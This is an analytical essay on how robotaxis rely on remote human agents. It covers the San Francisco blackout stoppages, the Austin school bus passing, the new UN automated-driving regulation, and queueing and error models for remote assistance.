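Countries adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, according to AFP in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules come in two versions, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and one under a 1998 agreement that includes the US and China but has no mutual acceptance.

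The 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185, does not yet bind anyone. It takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the members object within six months of a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members. AFP reports that the members who voted in June supported it unanimously, so it will probably come into force in January 2027.

The UN text calls roughly the same stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft relies mainly on a company's safety management, its written safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use, and less on strict pass-fail tests than Regulation No. 157 does. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise found no numerical performance requirements in the draft of the 1998 version.

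This approach helps with fallback because a safety case can deal with situations that need different responses. A fixed rule such as "always pull over" would have been wrong for Cruise, and "always stay put" would have been wrong in Wuhan. But the public and the police may find it harder to tell whether a company has broken a general duty to be safe than whether its car missed a ten-second limit.

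The regulation treats remote help much as SAE International does. According to a proposed clarification that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the ADS may need support with tactical choices but still performs the entire driving task. The ADS should therefore keep driving the car if it loses that support.

Companies have to report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition it needed to reach. In comments on the draft in April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that the text requires no report under this heading if the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. Under that reading, a robotaxi's controlled stop in the fast lane of an elevated road could count as a successful fallback. The company might still have to report the event for another reason, such as someone crashing into the car.

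## What happens when many cars ask at once?

Remote agents who usually answer within seconds may take many minutes when hundreds of cars ask at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars asked remote agents to confirm that they could cross the dark junctions, and some stayed stopped until an agent replied. The requests got through, but the agents could not keep up with them. In Wuhan, by contrast, the cars may have lost their connection altogether.

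### Remote agents as a queue

Remote agents work much like a call centre. Requests arrive, wait if every agent is busy, and leave once someone has answered. Four quantities describe the queue:

- the arrival rate *λ*, the number of requests per minute
- the handling time *h*, the average time an agent spends on one request
- the number of agents *n*
- the utilisation *λh*/*n*, the share of the agents' time that the requests take up

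If 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. At 112 requests a minute, their utilisation is 80%.

*Little's law* links the arrival rate to the number of open requests. If *R* is the average response time, the average number of requests open at any moment is

*L* = *λR*

If cars send 112 requests a minute and the average response time is half a minute, then by Little's law an average of 56 requests are open at once. The law holds for any queue that stays stable over a long period, regardless of the order in which agents handle the requests.

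The *Erlang C formula*, which grew out of the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new request finds every agent busy. Let *A* = *λh* be the workload, which is the number of agents the requests keep busy on average. The chance of having to wait is

*P* = *X*/(*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*A*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *A*) and *S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

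The average wait before an agent picks up a request is then *Ph*/(*n* − *A*). For 70 agents who take 30 seconds per request, the results are:

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 112 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 s |
| 126 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 s |
| 133 | 95% | 57% | 4.9 s |

Near full capacity, a small rise in requests makes the wait much longer. An increase from 126 to 133 requests a minute, which is less than 6%, roughly quadruples the average wait. At 140 or more requests a minute, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

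Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, at a steady average rate. That is fairly realistic on an ordinary day, because a car stuck behind a delivery van in Phoenix does not make a car in Atlanta request help. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at about the same time, so a manager who used the formula to set staffing levels would badly underestimate the wait.

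Little's law remains true in a power cut, but it deals in averages, which can hide one terrible evening in an otherwise normal month.

### A worked example

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, and they support a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if some are off the road. Waymo gives both numbers in the letter but treats the ratio as confidential.

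Suppose that 829 cars, the number that Waymo says drove in the blackout area that day, all ask at once and stay put until someone answers. Suppose also that all 70 agents are free, that each of them can handle this type of request, and that no other cars need help. The agents then work through the cars in 12 rounds:

| Time per answer | Requests cleared per minute | Average response time | Response time for the last car |
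|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 140 | 3.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90 s | 47 | 9.6 minutes | 18 minutes |

The example overstates how many cars could ask at once, because the 829 cars drove in the area over a period of 11 hours and were not all there at the same time. It also overstates how many agents could help them, because agents serve other cities too and can take only the types of request they are certified for. The number of agents on duty that evening is unknown, since the figure of 70 comes from a letter written two months later.

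The example also lets each car ask only once, when a trip across a blacked-out district may pass several dark signals. Suppose instead that 400 cars each drive for two minutes between signals and ask at every one. Little's law still works here if it covers the driving time as well as the wait:

number of cars = answers per minute × (driving time + response time)

At 30 seconds per answer, each car waits about 50 seconds at every signal, and about 120 of the 400 cars are stopped at any moment. At 90 seconds per answer, the wait rises to 6.6 minutes, and about 307 cars are stopped. The queue stops growing at that point only because a car stuck at one junction can't reach the next and ask again.

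### The San Francisco blackout

Drivers in California should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that the cars then wait until an agent has dealt with the request. The request is therefore blocking, and it keeps the car at a junction, which is one of the worst places to stop.

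The letter to Markey, written less than three weeks later, emphasises instead that the ADS keeps making its own decisions while a request is open. The two accounts do not strictly contradict, because staying stopped is also a decision. But a reader of the letter is unlikely to expect a car to wait at a junction until a person replies.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, city records from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

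| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the electricity substation where the outage began and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
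| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of obstructive driverless cars than at any other time that day |
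| 8:24 | Mawakana replies that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days later. They also had 1,593 stoppages in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC counts a stoppage when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stoppages the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the remaining 63 cases someone had to retrieve it.

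Some accounts give the number of stoppages as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The cars averaged nearly two stoppages each, and a Waymo spokesperson's figures in The Voice of San Francisco also imply that some stopped more than once.

Waymo points out that even the correct number includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, and says it can't be sure each car needed help. The 63 retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic. But the count leaves out every wait of under two minutes, and a car can block a junction in much less time than that. The stoppages add up to at least 53 hours.

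#### How long did the answers take?

The CPUC had asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action. The filing gives no figures for response times. It says only that agents usually answer "promptly" and that their responses that evening took "longer than typical". The two-minute threshold sets a minimum length for the stoppages, but not all of them involved a wait for an agent.

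City records contain better evidence of delay, though for calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services rather than requests from cars. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and SFMTA says they spent most of that time on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had therefore overloaded the staff who help the fire service move cars, as well as those who respond to the cars' own requests.

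Waymo had some warning of this weakness. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency admits it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut, which would have caused jams anyway. It also believes its figures are too low, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents.

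#### Was the office simply too small?

A shortage of agents does not fit the published numbers well, although it is the obvious explanation. Spread evenly over 11 hours, the 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Even if they had all happened within one hour and every car had asked for confirmation, the agents would have received about 117 requests a minute. Seventy free agents taking 30 seconds per request could have handled 140 a minute.

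So probably far fewer than 70 agents were available for these requests, or answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the requests came in sharp bursts. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, or requested help with the traffic jams as well as the signals. Waymo has the records to show what happened, but at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its staff declined to disclose the ratio of agents to cars or how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

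Waymo also kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after the requests began to surge. At the hearing, its staff said that the electricity company had been too optimistic about restoring power, and that Waymo had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent failure of the cars' software. That is a fair description of how the software handled the crossings, but the rule that made the cars wait was also part of the software.

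### Why a cautious check blocked the streets

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. One car waiting ten seconds for confirmation at a dark junction does little harm. The checks also worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's blog post.

When many cars ask for help at once in a large power cut, each request delays the cars behind it in the queue. Cars that stop in a junction also delay the traffic around them, and the resulting jam can create more unusual scenes that other cars need to ask about.

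The jam also shortens the wait that a check can justify. In the earlier example, where an error was as bad as an hour's delay, a check was worth a wait of up to 144 seconds. If the car also holds up five other vehicles, each second of waiting adds six seconds of total delay, so the limit falls to 24 seconds.

The cars' requests also combined two questions: whether the power was out across the district, and whether it was this car's turn to cross. The first is asynchronous, and one answer serves every car in the district for as long as the outage lasts. The turn to cross is synchronous because another driver may move at any moment, and only the ADS can keep checking. Because the cars sent hundreds of separate requests, people had to repeat the answer about the outage while their view of each junction went out of date.

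### Cars that block one another

Before Waymo had explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, all of which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. A poor system could make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

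Waymo's account of a backlog is evidence against a general loss of connection, but it is equally consistent with poor queue management and a shortage of agents. Smith's suspicion of poor queue management is reasonable because he had seen inadequate queue management systems elsewhere in the industry, but that doesn't show that Waymo had one.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In that case, the order in which an agent answers the cars affects how long they wait. Suppose four robotaxis stand nose to tail in one lane at a dark signal, and a single agent spends 30 seconds on each. If the agent starts at the front, the cars can leave after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, or 75 seconds on average. If the agent starts at the back, no car can move for 120 seconds. The first three answers may also have expired by then, in which case those cars have to ask again.

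A first-come, first-served queue does not prevent this, because the car at the front of the lane may not have been the first to ask. The agents need to know which cars are blocking which others. If four cars block each other in a ring around a junction, even answering them in the right order may not help unless one has room to reverse. Six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site.

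Smith also questions whether a car that behaves like this is Level 4. He argues that Level 3 may be the better label if the car simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. His proposal makes sense because the current definition is loose enough that a company could argue the point either way.

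### Which remedies would work?

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask for help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, ABC7).

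This answers the shared question once and leaves the turn-taking to the ADS, so it addresses the cause of the queue. The risk is that the car may make errors that the agents used to catch. That risk is small if the agents almost always told the car to go ahead, but neither the filing nor the blog post reports how often they gave a different answer.

The method also requires someone to notice the outage, mark the right area and send a message to the cars. Waymo has added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals, which should help people notice an outage sooner. If an earthquake cut off both the power and the mobile network, the message might never arrive. A car could cope better if it also inferred an outage on its own after passing several dark signals in a row.

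Triage, or answering the most urgent requests first, would help with the requests that remain. A car in front of an ambulance should come before one in a quiet street, and a car that is blocking five others should come before the five. According to SFCTA, Waymo has built such a system for operational problems, but the published description omits the ranking method. Triage does not increase the number of answers per minute, so shortening the most harmful waits makes less urgent cars wait longer.

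Companies could also keep more people in reserve. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the hearing, wants Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who criticised the companies for not disclosing request rates, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

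Keeping enough spare agents to handle a burst of requests would be expensive. Waymo would need 415 available agents to answer 829 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each. That is about six times the number it has on duty. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, and they would also need regular practice, since Waymo retrains its agents every six months. A small reserve makes more sense for the hotline, where the city needed a few dozen calls answered over five hours.

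Zoox limits demand instead. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. The Erlang C figures support acting early, because waits are still short at 80% utilisation and rise steeply after 90%. A fixed ratio of staff to cars, as in an early version of California's SB 1246, would be a cruder safeguard, because 43 cars per agent can be manageable on a quiet night but far too many in a blackout.

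However, a car may still ask for help after it is withdrawn, because it has to finish its trip and then find a parking space or drive to a depot, perhaps past more dark signals. This may be why the city's reports peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service. Reducing the fleet therefore works best when trouble builds slowly or the company knows about it in advance.

### What regulators have done since

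San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis, because California leaves that to the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the number of stoppages three weeks later, but said that this did not waive its confidentiality claims elsewhere.

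In the same filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the CPUC needed to address, because the cars had handled most dark signals and the company had already found improvements. The city replied that emergency planning should be mandatory. It asked for plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with public agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The city's case is stronger here, because Waymo's improvements deal mainly with dark signals and the next problem to affect many cars at once may be something else.

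The CPUC does not appear to have adopted any rule on outages since then. In August, Waymo announced that the commission had allowed it to expand to Sacramento and San Diego and serve more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). SB 1246's rule on communications capacity will not ensure that enough people are available to answer.

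The DMV took a tougher step on 17 November, barring Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, so it was not a response to the blackout.

### Later tests

In July 2026, another power cut in San Francisco affected traffic lights and nearly 7,000 customers, and Waymo paused its service for an hour, according to PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), a digest of local news reports. The outage was far smaller than December's, and the pause took cars off the road before they might have had to cross dark junctions. The episode is therefore some evidence that Waymo now suspends service sooner, but weaker evidence that its new instructions work at scale.

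Many cars can also get stuck at once without a power cut. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars sat in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor raised the problem with the state. Faster answers from remote staff would not have helped a car with a flat battery, and may not have helped one blocked by traffic.

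On 18 November, Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). Before the next storms, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It could do so because storms can be forecast, but it would have no such warning of a substation fire or an earthquake.

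Outsiders still can't easily tell whether the waits have become shorter. According to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a transport campaigner, Waymo reports the length of its stoppages to the CPUC but redacts it from the public version. Without those durations, the city cannot compare the cars' performance in July or November with what happened in December.

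## How reliable is the human answer?

A remote human can answer quickly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were on. The agent said no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

### The Austin school bus incident

The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms stuck out from its left side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

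NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account of case HWY26FH007, describes an empty robotaxi that was travelling in the opposite direction to a school bus and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the agent answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it, and there was no crash.

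The robotaxi's first reaction was therefore better than most nearby drivers', and the human check made things worse. It is still unclear why the agent answered "No". School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, because the NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. Its investigation, which began in late January, could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

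Several things could explain the mistake. The three cars that passed first drove between the robotaxi and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The bus's lights flash, so an agent who only glanced at the video could have looked while they were dark. The agent may also have assumed the signals were off because so many drivers were passing the bus. Waymo has since worked with the school district to test the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that it considers the lights part of the problem.

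The prompt was also ambiguous because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the questions had been separate, the ADS could have compared each answer with what its own sensors detected.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or saw an outdated picture. Both explanations seem unlikely. Waymo accepts foreign licences from its agents abroad, but this agent was in Michigan. The robotaxi had stopped for the bus before it sent the prompt, so a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly have hidden the signals.

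Using agents in the same country as the car would not have prevented this error either, since they can also misread a scene. Congressman Buddy Carter asked the Department of Transportation in February to investigate Waymo's agents in the Philippines, partly over their "situational awareness", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

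### When the software passed buses by itself

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this incident, and at least some of those cases did not involve a remote agent's answer.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said a software release from August 2025 had caused some of its cars to move off after stopping for a school bus. The cars are designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and some stopped cars then wrongly detected that they were blocking the bus and moved to clear its path.

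Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for a bus. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

These are the main cases with a published date:

| Date | What happened | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025, Atlanta | A robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off | None |
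| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Robotaxis received 12 citations for passing buses | The software wrongly judged that the car was in the bus's way |
| 12 January 2026, Austin | A robotaxi stopped, asked a remote agent and drove past | The agent answered "No"; the NTSB is still investigating the cause |
| 14 January 2026, Austin | A robotaxi passed a bus on a special-needs route | None |
| 25 March 2026, Austin | A robotaxi passed a bus that had stopped for students | None |

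The Atlanta case prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation, which the agency described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The NTSB added the March case to its own investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

The August software cannot have caused every passing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 passings and Atlanta's had recorded nine since May 2025. Any that happened between May and August came before the faulty release. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin district counted five passings after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

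NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the recall worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone catching the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta's reports rely on witnesses.

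Knowing how many of the later passings followed an agent's answer would help show whether Waymo has a wider problem with its remote assistance. If the software caused nearly all of them, the 12 January passing may have been a rare human mistake.

Waymo also told CBS News that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers, who committed over 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. Koopman estimates that the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Whether they are better or worse depends on Waymo's share of the traffic near school buses, which neither Waymo nor Koopman gives. Over a 36-week school year, 10,000 violations come to about 280 a week, while the Austin district counted 1.5 a week by Waymo. Waymo's cars were therefore worse than human drivers if they made up less than about 0.5% of that traffic.

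### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

Because of the Austin incident, Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances that their cars would refuse unsafe advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its ADS "can" reject suggestions.

The assurances are more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path around a van, the ADS can predict where the car will be at each moment and compare this with the positions of people and vehicles. It rejects the path if they would collide. Motional gives a similar example in its letter to Markey, of a car that will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path.

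An answer to a factual question is harder to check. Waymo has not explained how its software used the "No", but this is the likely sequence. The ADS has a rule that the car must stay stopped for a school bus with active signals. It could not determine with confidence whether the rule applied, so it sent the question to a remote human. Once the ADS treated the signals as off, the rule no longer applied, and the only remaining check was for a collision. The road ahead was clear, so the car drove on.

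The collision check could not replace the traffic rule. Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child hidden from drivers and sensors may step out from behind it. A car at 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, needs about 25 m to stop even if its software reacts in half a second. Waymo noted in the recall report that its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, but this lowers the risk only once the child is visible.

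There was some reason to doubt the agent's answer, since the ADS had already stopped for the bus. The ADS could have treated the "No" as evidence to weigh against what its sensors had detected.

### What makes remote agents go wrong?

A remote agent has to understand a scene without having seen what led up to it, although Waymo's agents can rewind the video. US road designers allow about 14 seconds for a complicated urban road, but that is for a driver who has been watching it all along.

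Poor video probably makes this harder. The crashes with poor video in the Munich simulator are only weak evidence, because those participants were steering the car, while an agent answering a question about a stationary car can look again.

A wider view does not always help either. A camera on the robotaxi's roof could show what is behind a low car but not what is behind a truck, and everyone watching the same video has the same blind spots. Someone standing on the pavement in Austin could probably have told immediately that the bus was loading.

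Agents may also feel pressure to answer quickly. Motional assesses its agents partly on speed, which is reasonable when a car is blocking traffic but could reward guessing. It also counts successfully completed requests, and a wrong answer might look successful if the car drives away without a crash. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, but that would not rule out mistakes like the one in Austin, where nobody crashed.

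Tiredness could add to the errors, and the companies manage it differently. May Mobility's agents get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, in shifts of under eight hours. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks. Aurora also trains them to manage fatigue and limits their use of personal devices in the workspace. Neither company publishes error rates, so outsiders can't compare the results.

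#### Agreeing with the machine

An agent who mostly approves the car's proposals could stop examining them closely. Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect this, because if 98% of the car's plans are good, an agent who approves all of them without looking is right 98% of the time. That agent delays the car without catching any of the bad plans.

A better measure looks at bad plans and good plans separately. Let *p* be the share of plans that are bad, *k* the share of bad plans that agents catch, and *f* the share of good plans that agents mistakenly replace with bad ones. The share that is still bad after the check is

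*q* = *p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that 2% of plans are bad and agents catch 80% of them. If agents also spoil 1% of the good plans, *q* is about 1.4%, a modest improvement. If they spoil 2%, *q* is about 2.4%, and the car would do better without them. When the software is usually right, even a small rate of human mistakes can add more errors than the agents catch.

Companies could measure both rates by adding simulated requests, whose correct answers are known, to agents' ordinary shifts. May Mobility already has part of what it needs to do this, because it reviews past requests and turns those that an agent could have handled better into training simulations. It also discusses those requests with the agent.

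A human mistake can also affect later trips. Motional says plans that people have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data" for its software. If an approved plan was wrong and nobody noticed, the software could learn to repeat the mistake across the fleet without human review.

### When does asking pay?

Asking a person pays if the fall in the chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the delay:

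(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *c* × *R*

As before, *C* is the loss from an error, *c* is the loss from each second of waiting, and *R* is the response time. Losses can be measured in vehicle-seconds, where one vehicle-second is one vehicle held up for one second.

Take a car that has stopped in front of something that may be an empty bag. Its own choice has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check by an agent lowers this to 2%. An error would damage the car and cost the equivalent of 600 vehicle-seconds. The agent takes ten seconds to answer. All these numbers are invented:

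| | Quiet street | Blocked junction |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles held up, including the car | 1 | 13 |
| Benefit of asking (8% of 600) | 48 | 48 |
| Cost of a ten-second wait | 10 | 130 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 48 s | 3.7 s |

Asking is clearly worthwhile on the quiet street, but at the junction it loses more vehicle-seconds than it saves. If poor video raised the agent's error rate from 2% to 8%, the benefit would fall to 12 vehicle-seconds. Asking would then be barely worthwhile on the quiet street, and at the junction it would be worthwhile only if the wait were less than a second.

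Even so, a car in a junction should not always guess when other drivers are waiting. If the object might be a person, an error could do far more harm than 600 vehicle-seconds of delay, and would justify a much longer wait. The car may also have a better option, such as backing out of the junction or pulling over on the near side before it asks, so that it can wait for an answer without holding up a dozen other vehicles.

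The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for a school bus. If the agent mistakenly says the signals are on, some drivers lose half a minute, but if the agent mistakenly says they are off, a car may drive past children crossing the road. An answer that lets the car go should therefore need stronger evidence than one that keeps it stopped.

### Staying stopped when the sensors disagree

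A car can combine an agent's answer with its own evidence by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Let *s* be the chance, according to the car's sensors, that the bus's signals are on. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, which for simplicity is the same for both kinds of mistake. If the agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are on is

*se* / (*se* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*))

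With an agent who is wrong 2% of the time, the results are:

| Chance that the signals are on, before asking | Chance after the agent answers "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 28% |

If the car was nearly sure that the signals were on, they may well be on even if a reliable agent says they are off. The formula assumes that the sensors and the agent make independent mistakes. But if a passing truck hid the stop arms from the cameras, both could be wrong for the same reason.

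The car then has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Suppose that waiting for the bus to leave delays four vehicles by 30 seconds each, a total of 120 vehicle-seconds, and that illegally passing a bus is as bad as 10,000 vehicle-seconds of delay. The car should stay stopped whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds 1.2% (120 divided by 10,000). It would therefore stay stopped in all three cases in the table, whatever a single agent said.

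The extra wait is short because the disagreement ends when the bus drives off. A disagreement about a fallen branch could last until someone came to move the branch. In a power cut with hundreds of cars at dark traffic signals, cars that refused to go when an agent told them to could make the jam worse. The method therefore suits cases where a wrong "go" could hurt someone and the car can wait without blocking others.

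### A second reviewer

A company could also require two agents to agree before the car moves. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both give the same wrong answer in 0.04% of cases.

The real gain would probably be smaller because both agents watch the same video. If a misleading picture causes half of each agent's errors, both are wrong about 1% of the time, so the second agent halves the error rate instead of cutting it to a fiftieth. A different camera angle or a second question could help more than another agent watching the same video. The second agent should also answer without knowing what the first one said, or it may simply agree.

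If two agents each take ten seconds to answer, the car waits twenty seconds when they work in turn. When they work at the same time, the car waits for the slower one. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten seconds, the chance that both answers arrive in that time is only 81%.

The second review also takes staff time. In the earlier queueing example, 70 requests a minute kept 70 agents busy half the time. Checking every request twice would keep them busy all the time, and the queue would grow without limit. It would be more practical to ask for a second review only when the first answer would let the car pass a possible school bus, enter a closed road or do something else that could endanger people.

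### Answers that expire

A correct answer can also become outdated before the car acts on it. For example, a school bus driver may switch on the signals just after an agent has correctly reported that they are off. This does not appear to be what happened in Austin, where the robotaxi stopped for the bus before it sent its question.

How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the question. If a scene changes at random once every *T* seconds on average, the chance that it has changed after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where e is about 2.718. For a bus whose signals change about once a minute and a row of cones that someone moves about once an hour, this gives:

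| Age of the picture | Bus signals have changed | Cones have moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10 s | 15% | 0.3% |
| 30 s | 39% | 0.8% |

A system should stop accepting answers about bus signals much sooner than answers about cones. It should measure an answer's age from when the camera captured the picture, because an agent who takes 20 seconds to decide sends an answer that is already at least 20 seconds old.

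May Mobility lists blocking expired commands under cybersecurity, so the main purpose may be to stop attackers from reusing old messages. The company does not say how long a command stays valid or whether that time depends on the scene.

When an answer expires, the car has to ask again and wait longer. If each attempt takes ten seconds and one answer in five expires, the car waits 12.5 seconds on average for a usable one. If answers from a busy office take 30 seconds to arrive and expire after 20, none are usable, and the repeated requests make the queue longer. The car then needs to stop asking and find a safe option by itself.

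The car can cancel a human's answer when it detects a relevant change, as well as when a time limit expires. If the human answered "No" to a question about a school bus, the car should discard that answer as soon as its sensors detect a flashing red light, an extended stop arm or a child near the road. This check adds little delay if nothing changes, but it fails if the sensors miss the change.

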